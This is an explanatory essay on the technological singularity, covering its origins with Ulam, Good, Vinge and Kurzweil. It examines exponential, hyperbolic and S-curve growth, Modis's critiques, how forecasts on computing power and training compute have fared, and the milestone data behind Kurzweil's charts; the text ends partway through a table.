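# The technological singularity and its critics: extrapolation, selection and the wish to escape death

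## What the singularity means and who objects to it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too deep for people to predict. Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point where a quantity goes to infinity, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Most people who know the technological version know it from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who has predicted dates for it.

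Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to occur in 2045. Along the way, robots small enough to travel in the bloodstream would fight disease, take over the work of organs and extend the brain. The technology for mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer, would exist by about 2040. By the end of the century, the nonbiological part of human intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided brain. People could "live as long as we want", which Kurzweil distinguished from living forever. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept both the 2029 and 2045 dates.

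That is several forecasts, and people can accept one without accepting the rest. The meaning of "singularity" has also changed over the years, so supporters and critics can easily misunderstand each other.

### From a remark to a business slogan

The earliest known use of the term in this sense is second-hand. In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, although later writers, Kurzweil among them, quote it as von Neumann's own. It contains nothing about thinking machines. (The historian Henry Adams had extrapolated a similar acceleration, without the word, as early as 1904.)

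The British mathematician I. J. Good contributed the argument about machines in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would design an even better one, and the process would repeat. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Kurzweil quotes the passage in his 2005 book without that condition. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

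Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines, first in a January 1983 magazine column and then at length in a paper for a NASA symposium ten years later. In that paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year forecast for three decades, so he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for several routes, including computers or networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. If the singularity was not going to happen, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to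 sustain it.

Kurzweil arrived at the idea in stages. His first book, which he wrote in the 1980s, ended with machines that nobody could tell from people, and he found it hard to see past that point. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life after it. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially because each technology helps to build the next, even though any single technology eventually reaches its limits. He estimated that the overall pace of progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings multiply the pace by 1,024, which is the basis for his claim that the twenty-first century will see about a thousand times as much change as the twentieth.

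By the mid-2020s, technology executives were describing the singularity as already under way. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," wrote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at the start of his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. Fortune (2025) reported a heated argument about it on social media. Within eighteen months such claims were almost routine. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), published in the same magazine, collected similar statements from that year alone. Elon Musk announced in January that the singularity had begun, and Altman agreed in July. The founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors in August that the world had entered it on January 1, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, dated it to the same year in front of the International Monetary Fund. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious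 and spoke of being in the "foothills".

As evidence, Stripe reported that the number of firms incorporating through one of its products had more than doubled, and that new sign-ups were up 50% on the year before. Those are large increases, but they are a long way from robots in the bloodstream, and Stripe's founders admitted that the term "singularity" is fuzzy.

### Three claims under one name

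Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed nine meanings of "singularity" in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. They include a shift to a new form of social organisation, a crisis caused by too much complexity and even the moment when growth starts to slow. Most claims about the singularity fall into three larger groups.

*Accelerating change* is the claim that technology of all kinds is improving at an increasing rate and will continue to. It doesn't strictly require a superhuman machine. Kurzweil starts from this claim, and von Neumann's remark also falls under it.

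An *intelligence explosion* is the loop Good described. It requires a machine that can improve on its own design, and it could in principle happen even if most other technology had been advancing slowly.

*Prediction horizon* is a claim about knowledge, that people today cannot work out what will happen once minds greater than ours are making the decisions. Vinge called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded". He regarded superhuman intelligence as its essence, and thought that without such intelligence the world would simply get a glut of riches.

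These claims can support one another, since a fast enough intelligence explosion would presumably speed up everything else and make the result hard to foresee. But they also conflict, most obviously in Kurzweil's case. He extends his curves through 2045 and describes what lies beyond. In the 2001 essay he defended doing this, arguing that people have enough power of abstraction to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. Someone who takes Vinge's horizon seriously can't accept that. Kurzweil also conceded that his curve has no mathematical break. Growth stays finite and looks like a rupture only to people whose brains have stayed the same. On this reading, 2045 is when he expected machines to reach a level of capability he judged transformative, and nothing special happens to the curve that year. Altman takes much the same view, describing a singularity that happens "bit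 by bit" along one smooth exponential.

Good's argument is about the design of machines, not human lifespans. A prediction horizon gives no grounds for expecting immortality, since it means only that we don't know what will happen. Accelerating change doesn't lead to immortality by itself either. Altman's essay, for example, predicts accelerating change but not an end to death. He expects much faster science, very cheap intelligence, the loss of whole classes of jobs and perhaps brain-computer links for people who want to "plug in".

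Kurzweil gets the promise of escaping death by adding two premises to accelerating change: that ageing is a technical problem the same exponential progress will solve, and that people will merge with their machines and so outlast their bodies. Kahn describes the escape from biology as Kurzweil's twist on Vinge, which is mostly fair. Vinge had mentioned immortality in 1993, but only while imagining that people could shape the singularity to suit their most extravagant hopes, and he immediately doubted its value. He wrote that a mind of fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person, and that a mind that kept growing would end up with little fellow-feeling for its original self.

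In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Susan Schneider raises a related worry that after enough enhancement, the one who remains may be somebody else, and the original person may have died without noticing. Kurzweil answers that a person is a pattern. The particles in a brain change within weeks while the pattern continues, so in his view a change of material need not be fatal. It is harder to say whether a pattern that has also grown enormously is still the same pattern, and Vinge's doubt applies to that case.

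### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

Much of the argument is about the shapes of curves, and people often say "exponential" when they only mean "fast". Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in every period. A quantity that doubles each year grows exponentially, and so does a savings account that earns 2% a year. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, however long it continues.

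In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. It is the only one of the three shapes with a singularity in the mathematical sense.

An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, slows at the midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. The usual example is the spread of a new product through a fixed population, because nearly everyone who wants the product eventually has it.

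In the table, all three curves start at 1. The exponential curve doubles every period, the S-curve grows at almost the same rate at first but has a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at period 10.

| Period | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.7 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 2.5 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 5 | 72 |
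| 9 | 512 | 10 | 84 |
| 10 | 1,024 | infinite | 91 |

At period 2 the exponential and the S-curve have nearly the same value, so someone with slightly noisy data only up to that point couldn't tell the two apart. By period 10 they differ by a factor of eleven. The hyperbolic column is misleading in the opposite direction, since it looks the least dramatic of the three for most of the ten periods. Its first doubling takes five periods, the next takes two and a half, and the one after that takes one and a quarter. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into ten periods.

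Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led some critics to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical, when few if any of its supporters believe in literally infinite progress. A hyperbolic fit can still be informative if it describes the data well up to some point, because it then implies that the system must change its behaviour before the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Kurzweil's claim lies between the first two columns. He argues that computing shows "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. Such growth eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date.

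### The charges and the critics

Objections to the singularity come from people who have little in common with each other, but they mostly reduce to three charges.

The charge of **extrapolation** is that the forecast extends a pattern beyond the range of past data without good reason. Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a professional forecaster, argues that anything subject to competition eventually meets a limit and so follows an S-curve. He and Kurzweil have long quarrelled, though Kurzweil took much of his historical data from Modis. The physicist Paul Davies, reviewing Kurzweil's 2005 book, objected that exponential growth never lasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu refuses to estimate the effects of AI more than about ten years ahead, and his estimates within that span are modest. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that the amount of research needed to keep various technologies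 improving is rising steeply. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, thought that singularity enthusiasts had underestimated how many obstacles stand between existing systems and anything like general intelligence.

A **selection effect** is a distortion that arises because the cases observed are not a fair sample, and critics see two of them here. The first affects timelines of history, because whoever draws up the list of milestones decides what counts as one. The second affects forecasts, because the people who publish dates for the singularity are mostly those already excited by the idea. An old suspicion, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, is that such people tend to choose dates just inside their own expected lifetimes. Surveys of experts can have the same problem. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) note that about two-thirds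 of the respondents to polls the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* came from conferences that the pollsters themselves had run.

The charge of **motive** is that people believe in the singularity because they want to, above all because they don't want to die. The philosopher John Gray says the idea resembles apocalyptic myths, in which a single event interrupts history and transforms the world. The essayist Megan O'Gieblyn has described how it resembles the ideas of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, argued with two colleagues that belief in the singularity rests on faith. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a political version of the charge, arguing that an ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics underlies the optimism.

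The three charges should be judged separately. A forecaster's fear of death does not settle whether the forecast is right, and a group may be unrepresentative because its members know more than other people. The extrapolation charge, if correct, directly undermines the 2045 date. The motive charge bears mainly on the promise of long life, and applies much less to someone like Good, whose argument offers the believer no such reward. All three charges can also be made against the critics, who have their own favourite curves, professional circles and reasons for wanting the future to stay recognisable.

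### A dispute about how history works

Fisher and Severini, both of Georgetown University's government department, argue that the two sides disagree less about computers than about history. They first divide people by whether they think advanced AI will transform society at all, a question that comes before whether it would be good or bad. "Transformationalists" think it will, while "skeptics" doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Fisher and Severini then divide each camp by how much certainty its members claim.

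Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, hold that the transformation is inevitable. Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, whatever governments do. Kurzweil treats acceleration as a tendency of the universe that runs from the first atoms through life and brains to machines. Weak transformationalists, typified by Bostrom, say only that the transformation is likely, because it depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and neither is guaranteed.

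Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but object to how Kurzweil does it. Modis is the clearest case, because he too fits one type of curve to a very wide range of history but prefers a different curve. Kurzweil has even said that the two of them disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take. Strong skeptics such as Boden and Acemoglu think forecasts over such distances are either meaningless or not worth making. Fisher and Severini also count among the strong skeptics the philosophers of mind John Searle and Colin McGinn, who doubt whether a machine could have real intelligence at all.

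This sorting doesn't match the usual division between believers and realists. Fisher and Severini criticize Modis almost as harshly as they do Kurzweil, arguing that an S-curve is also an assumption about how history goes. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and got a ceiling of about 72% of the population. Use in the United States has since passed 90%. Modis had called the number notional, but the example shows that a ceiling estimated from a half-finished curve can be as unreliable as an exponential.

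Fisher and Severini identify three questions that every position, whatever its label, has to answer, openly or by assumption. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could we recognise it if it did? How far back, and how far forward, may a forecaster reasonably look? And do new ideas overcome bottlenecks faster than new bottlenecks appear? If they do, the result is a singularity. If they are slower, the result is stagnation, and if the two keep pace, growth is steady. A transformationalist needs favourable answers to all three questions, while a skeptic needs only one unfavourable answer, so Fisher and Severini think the transformationalists have the heavier burden of argument.

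They also say that none of these questions is open to scientific proof, which is probably too strong. Economists can measure, at least roughly, whether research is getting harder, and that bears on bottlenecks. The evidence about intelligence has also changed since they wrote in January 2025, when they could cite Acemoglu's argument that systems trained on human behaviour would not do better than humans. In October 2026, as Kahn recounts, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 unsolved problems, including famous conjectures that mathematicians had long failed to prove. This counts heavily against Acemoglu's point about performance but does not affect Searle's, because a philosopher who thinks intelligence is biological can accept every proof and still deny that the machine understood it.

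Fisher and Severini's point about belief seems the hardest part of their case to answer with data. Vinge argued that competition was one reason nobody could stop the singularity, because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Fisher and Severini reverse this reasoning by arguing that companies and states that regard the singularity as inevitable will race to reach it before their rivals. If it does arrive, a large part of the reason may be that enough powerful people were convinced it would.

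## The trend in computing power: exponential or S-curve

Kurzweil's 2045 date rests mainly on one trend, the growth in how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. The best-known part of that trend is Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip was doubling every year. Ten years later he revised his estimate of the doubling time to two years, and chipmakers kept roughly to that pace for decades.

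Kurzweil considers transistor counts too narrow a measure. For his 2001 essay he took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and worked out how many calculations per second each delivered per $1,000, in constant dollars. The machines span five successive technologies, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators like those of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and chips. Moore's law describes only the fifth. He plotted the machines on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth looks like a straight line, and his line bent upwards because the growth was speeding up. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

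### From the chart to 2045

In an appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil puts his law into equations. Suppose that computing power per dollar is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Then, for some constant c,

dW/dt = c × W

which is ordinary exponential growth. That isn't enough to make the line bend upwards, so he adds the assumption that spending on computing also grows exponentially. The equation becomes

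dW/dt = c × e^(kt) × W

which gives the double exponential he sees in computing. The upward bend therefore depends on ever more money going into computers. If spending levelled off, the same equations would give ordinary exponential growth again.

He also fitted a formula to the historical machines, with S standing for calculations per second per $1,000:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

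This gives 0.00001 for 1900, about 2.5 billion for 2000 and 10^16 for 2023, which is also his estimate of a human brain's computing capacity. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16. In 2005 he used 10^16 for a machine that reproduces what each region of the brain does, and about 10^19 for one that simulates every neuron in detail. Some other estimates were around 10^14.

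That range covers a factor of 100,000, but Kurzweil wasn't much troubled by it. When a quantity doubles every year, being wrong by a factor of 1,000 shifts the date by only ten years. He is right as long as growth stays exponential. If it levels off, computing power might never reach the higher estimate.

The appendix puts brain-level computing for $1,000 at around 2023, and for one cent at around 2037. (In Kurzweil's question-and-answer page about the book, the first of those dates is 2020.) A further calculation leads to the singularity itself. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reconstructed it from the book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*:

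1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add at least 10^26 calculations per second.
3. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each also come to 10^26. One year's production will therefore match the whole human race.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10^26. One year's production will then be a billion times as powerful as all human brains together.

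Kurzweil places the singularity at the fourth step because he thinks the events of the early 2030s will not yet be profound enough. AI Impacts could not find a reason why a billion is the right multiple, or why building enough computers each year to match the human race would not already be disruptive. The calculation also compares the computers produced in one year with all living human brains, though this matters less if computers last only a few years. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, presents the law of accelerating returns as his proof that the singularity is inevitable. A fitted curve and a threshold that Kurzweil chose himself are not enough to prove that.

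### Correlations, knees and ceilings

Modis reviewed the 2005 book for a forecasting journal in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) and admitted that he gave up reading around page 150. He first objects to the squared correlation coefficient, R², which Kurzweil printed on his charts as a mark of quality. R² measures how closely two sets of values rise and fall together, with a maximum of 1. But a nearly vertical line and a nearly flat one are perfectly correlated, even though neither describes the other well. A better test adds up the squared distances between the curve and the data points.

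Modis's second complaint is about the "knee", the stage at which an exponential curve supposedly turns explosive. An exponential grows by the same percentage in every equal interval of time, so it has no such stage. Modis drew one exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. Kurzweil still uses the idea in *The Singularity is Nearer*, where he writes that in the early 2020s we entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve". One page earlier, a logarithmic chart shows the same trend as roughly a straight line.

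The third complaint, that real growth follows an S-curve, is the most important. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, describes growth with the logistic equation:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time of the midpoint and α sets the steepness. The growth rate is proportional to both the current size and the share of the ceiling that remains. The standard example is rabbits in a fenced field. When there are few rabbits, each new one adds to the breeding and the population grows exponentially, but growth slows as the grass runs out.

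In his worked example, the ceiling is 100, α is 0.1 and the midpoint is at t = 50. The exponential 100 × e^(0.1(t − 50)) matches this curve early on. The table adds a second S-curve with the same early growth and a ceiling ten times as high.

| Time | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 100 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 13.4 |
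| 40 | 36.8 | 26.9 | 35.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 60 | 272 | 73 | 214 |
| 70 | 739 | 88 | 425 |

If E is the exponential's value at some moment and M is the ceiling, the S-curve's value is E / (1 + E/M). The ceiling affects this value only through the fraction E/M, which is tiny at first. At t = 20 the fraction is 5% for the lower ceiling and 0.5% for the higher one, so a measurement error of 5% is enough to hide the effect of both. By t = 70, however, the exponential is eight times as high as the lower S-curve. Better fitting methods won't help much, because the early data contain almost no information about the ceiling.

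Modis gives real examples of this. Cumulative oil production in the United States fitted an exponential about as well as an S-curve from 1859 to 1951, and the two diverged only after that. World population is a more awkward example for him, because the ceiling he gets depends on where the data begin. Twentieth-century data give a ceiling of about 9 billion people. The same method applied to data since the time of Christ gives 1,750 billion, almost 200 times as many, to be reached by the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way.

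Modis tries to get round the problem by asking how high the ceiling is when people first notice an explosion. He calculates that when an exponential is 15% above its S-curve, the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, so about a sevenfold increase remains. But this is only a minimum, because if the data still look exponential, the ceiling is at least seven times higher and could be a million times higher. To get a maximum, he has to assume that nothing below about a tenth of its final size can seriously affect society. He supports this with three cases (oil, transistors and population) in which he placed the knee himself, after arguing that the position of a knee is subjective. In 2006 he had placed the knees in the same three cases at 3% to 28% of the ceiling, and in 2012 he placed them at 7% to 13%.

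### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil had accepted much of this before Modis wrote his review. In the 2001 essay he calls Moore's law an S-curve, but he argues that computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially because each new technology starts its own S-curve where the last one flattens. He counts at least four such replacements in the history of computing, including the move to transistors when vacuum tubes could shrink no further. He also argues that technology, unlike a rabbit population that runs out of grass, draws on nearly unbounded resources. These are the tools that each generation passes to the next and the variety of conditions in which people use them. He expects matter and energy to set a limit eventually, though not in this century.

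Modis answers that successive S-curves together form a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, the combined curve levelled off. Modis is right about anything with a finite total, and both men agree that there is a final ceiling. But his argument doesn't show when growth will level off, because the larger S-curve is as hard to predict from its early part as any other.

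Modis proposes judging how far growth has progressed by how long its successive waves last. In his construction, the waves last longest around the middle of the overall S-curve and get shorter towards either end, so shortening waves mean that more than half of the growth is over. Kurzweil takes the shortening gaps between technologies as evidence of acceleration, but Modis would take them as a sign of exhaustion. Modis tried the method on Microsoft's Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest before its successor came out, and the next two versions lasted a little over half as long, so he concluded that the technology was 69% to 80% exhausted and would finish by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP.

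US oil production, his prime example of an S-curve, has since followed the pattern Kurzweil describes, in which a new technology starts a new curve. On a logistic curve, yearly production should keep falling after the midpoint. Instead, once drillers learned to extract oil from shale, US output rose for most of a decade and in 2018 passed the record it had set in 1970. This doesn't show that a replacement technology always arrives in time, but it does show that even a well-fitted ceiling is a poor guide to future production when one does.

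### How both men's forecasts have fared

Modis made three further forecasts in 2012 that official or manufacturers' figures can now test.

He expected the number of transistors per processor to level off by the late 2020s, after growing by a factor of eight at most. He took the expected arrival of Intel's Poulson processor that year as support for his S-curve. Poulson had 3.1 billion transistors, so his ceiling was about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell, a 2024 AI processor that joins two pieces of silicon, has 208 billion. From Poulson to the M3 Max, the count doubled about every two and a quarter years, slightly slower than Moore's law.

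Modis predicted that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, then grow slowly for about a decade before a new S-curve began. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that keeps these statistics, estimates that 5.5 billion people, 68% of the world, were online in 2024. Even if everyone in the United States and the EU was online, so were about 64% of people elsewhere. Modis didn't mean the 33% ceiling to be permanent, since he had said that Africa, China and India would come online eventually, but the long slowdown he expected didn't happen.

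Modis forecast that growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) would slow progressively from 2013. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the economy grew by about 2% in 2013, 2.9% in 2023 and 2.8% in 2024, after inflation. This is a weaker test than the other two, because an S-curve slows only gradually around its midpoint and the pandemic disrupted the middle of the period. Modis had relied on a logistic curve that fit three times better than an exponential by the squared-distance test. But a logistic curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best logistic can never fit worse than the best exponential, and some improvement was guaranteed.

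Kurzweil's curve has proved more accurate than these ceilings, though less accurate than he suggests. In 2024 he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, and gave a doubling time of about sixteen months. He described this as "on schedule". But in 2005 he had said that the doubling time was one year and getting shorter. Eighteen yearly doublings would have multiplied computing per dollar by about 262,000, roughly 23 times the increase he reported. Modis was right to doubt the double exponential in particular.

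The brain-level date slipped as a result. Kurzweil gives the latest figure as half a trillion calculations per second per dollar in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, an article for the Next Big Idea Club. That makes 5 × 10^14 for $1,000, a twentieth of the 10^16 he had forecast. (He gave 135 billion per dollar in an interview with Science Friday, but the total increase since 1939 that he cites in both places matches only the larger number.) At one doubling every sixteen months, a 20-fold increase takes just under six years, which moves the brain-level date from the early 2020s to about 2029, a modest error for a forecast made in 2005.

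The slower pace delays the 2045 milestone far more. Starting from 5 × 10^14 in 2023, $1,000 reaches 10^17, the level at which a year's production of computing matches the human race, in about 2033, which agrees with the book. Growing by another factor of a billion takes thirty more doublings, or forty years at sixteen months each. On Kurzweil's original definition, and with the yearly spending he assumed, the singularity would then arrive in about 2073. He has kept the 2045 date, but the 2024 book describes it as the time by which people will have extended their minds "many millions-fold" and drops the billion-fold comparison with all of humanity.

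Kurzweil also expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to become the sixth paradigm. Most of the growth he predicted came instead from graphics processors, silicon chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. Their design is new, but they belong to the fifth paradigm. Growth continued even though he had the mechanism wrong, which is some support for his view that the overall trend is easier to predict than the technologies behind it.

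### Whether more computing means more intelligence

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) describes an argument, made by several AI researchers, that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The first premise is that cheap hardware will exceed the computing power of the human brain within a few decades. The second is that people will probably develop the software for human-level AI within another two decades. Trend data on computing power support only the first premise, so a forecast of human-level AI also needs evidence for the second.

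Kurzweil agrees that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". In 2005 he expected the software to come from the brain itself. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of scan databases were doubling every year, so he thought scientists would have effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts points out that he never compared this progress with hardware progress in terms of years, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready on time. The argument also moves from measuring the brain to understanding it, but a scan with twice the detail may not explain how the brain works.

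The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticizes this kind of leap in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). Moore's law held for chips, he argues, partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it. Enthusiasts then applied the same curve to biology, medicine and the study of the mind, where no industry was working to such a plan. His example from medical testing amounts to an extrapolation of an extrapolation. People expected a Moore's law of diagnosis because chips could take many measurements from a drop of blood, although doctors already had more data than they could use.

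Nordmann's other example was communication between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer by thought, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Some concluded that the method would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and that no trend line showed how to remove that limit. The method did not reach the speed of speech by 2020. But in 2023 teams at Stanford and at the University of California, San Francisco, reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. Because the implants decoded attempted speech, users no longer had to concentrate on each bit. Nordmann was right that the curve gave no reason to expect this, but if he thought the limit was permanent, he was mistaken.

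The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), also thought that software was the bigger bottleneck, because the right algorithms were missing and nobody could say how far off they were. The record up to then supported his view, since hardware had improved about a billionfold from 1970 and machine intelligence had improved far less. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar point in a critique described in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, adding that even the hardware gains took increasing design effort.

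But hardware and software were less separate than this suggests, because what looked like a software problem was largely a lack of computing power. In the 2024 book Kurzweil recalls visiting the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1964 to see the Perceptron, an early neural network, which is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of its connections. The Perceptron had a single layer. Rosenblatt thought more layers would make it much more capable, but he died in 1971 without having tested the idea. Networks with many layers needed far more computing than anyone could afford at the time. Between 1969 and 2016 the price of computing fell by a factor of about 2.8 billion, and in the 2010s these networks began to work.

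This history supports Shulman and Sandberg's second premise, that cheap computing makes it much easier to find the software. It gives less support to Kurzweil's 2005 account, because the successful systems learned mostly from text and images and drew little on brain scans.

### Training compute up to 2026

The clearest recent evidence comes from training compute, the total number of calculations used to build an AI model. In *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the research institute Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has been growing fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. That is three times as fast as Kurzweil's figure for computing per dollar.

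Cheaper computing explains only part of that growth. Doubling every sixteen months means growing about 1.7 times a year, which is roughly a third of fivefold annual growth on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from using more chips and using them for longer. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth to the number of chips in one analysis, and about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs in another. So in recent years the money term in Kurzweil's equations, which he added to explain a bend in the historical data, has mattered more than the improvement of the machines.

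More computing and data have consistently produced better models, as Epoch AI reports in *AI scaling*, and a 2026 model produced the mathematical proofs that OpenAI posted in October. The price of a given level of performance also fell by a factor of more than ten between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI. Hardware getting cheaper at Kurzweil's rate would account for a factor of less than three. Better software and competition between suppliers must explain most of the difference, so a chart of hardware alone now understates how fast AI is becoming available. Anyone who extrapolated from the years before 2010 and expected hardware to keep improving without much gain in intelligence has so far been wrong.

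None of this shows that a billion times more computing would produce a billion times more intelligence. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of model capability. Since developers introduced models that reason step by step before answering, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, while training compute has multiplied. The points are not units of intelligence, so 14 of them may represent a small advance or an enormous one, and the steady rise does not show that progress is linear. For the same reason, nobody can use the index to measure how far a model is from Kurzweil's "one billion times more powerful". Kurzweil can count calculations, but he has no comparable unit for what they achieve.

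The fivefold growth also has visible limits of the kind Modis would expect. Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a company that trains for too long is overtaken by rivals who start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects that this could slow the growth of training compute after 2027. The leading companies' computing power has also been growing faster than the supply of chips, because they have been taking a larger share of it. Once they hold most of the supply, their growth will depend on total production, which Epoch AI puts at about 2.5 times more computing power each year. Speeding up production would take more money, and investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI thinks a further acceleration from that level would require "dramatic economic changes".

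Modis expected the limit to come from demand, because people would stop wanting more computing power, as they had stopped wanting faster cars. So far buyers have taken everything chipmakers can produce, and the nearer limits are on supply. If its growth slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, training compute would still double every nine months, faster than computing per dollar did at any time on Kurzweil's chart.

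## Dates read from the long run of history

Kurzweil's chart of computing power covers little more than a century. To argue that acceleration is far older than computers, he began his 2005 book with charts that run from the Big Bang to the internet. Each dot marks a milestone, such as the first mammals or the printing press. Its horizontal position shows how long ago the milestone occurred, and its vertical position shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic. The dots fall close to a straight line, with the time between milestones shrinking towards the present.

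### Where the milestones came from

The data behind those charts, some of the best-known evidence for the singularity, came from two articles by Modis, one of its most persistent critics. He had gathered lists of turning points from scientists and reference works, with 302 events between them. He sorted the events into time buckets that get wider further back, and took the peaks as 28 "canonical" milestones. One of these, dated to 100 years before 2000, combines modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane. The next combines DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War and Sputnik. The last, which he dated to 1995, combines the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

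In his 2006 review, Modis complained that Kurzweil had never checked the quality of these lists. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer had sent one without dates, and Modis added the dates himself. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses. Both were heavily influenced by the other twelve lists, one of which was a homework assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" covered the whole span with dates. Kurzweil then counted an average of thirteen of the lists as a fifteenth independent source.

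The biologist P. Z. Myers has charged that the early evolutionary milestones were picked to fit the line. The natural defence is that many lists agree. Twelve independent lists that all show the same crowding would still be decent evidence, unless their compilers shared a bias. The method also produces some of the regularity, because if the buckets widen by a constant factor and each peak becomes one milestone, the milestones will tend to be spaced by a roughly constant factor too.

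### One list, two futures

Modis wanted to measure how much change each milestone brought. He started from a definition:

importance = change × time to the next milestone

He then assumed that all 28 milestones were about equally important, since each was of the highest rank. That gives

change = importance / time to the next milestone

If importance is 1, the cluster with DNA and the transistor has a "change" score of 1/45, or about 0.022, because the internet followed 45 years later. With importance fixed, the score depends only on the dates. It would have been higher if the internet had come sooner, regardless of what the transistor itself had done.

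Modis fitted two curves to these scores, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of an S-curve. The two matched the past almost equally well but gave very different forecasts. The S-curve fit slightly better, which Modis admitted was a weak argument for it.

| Milestone after the internet | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
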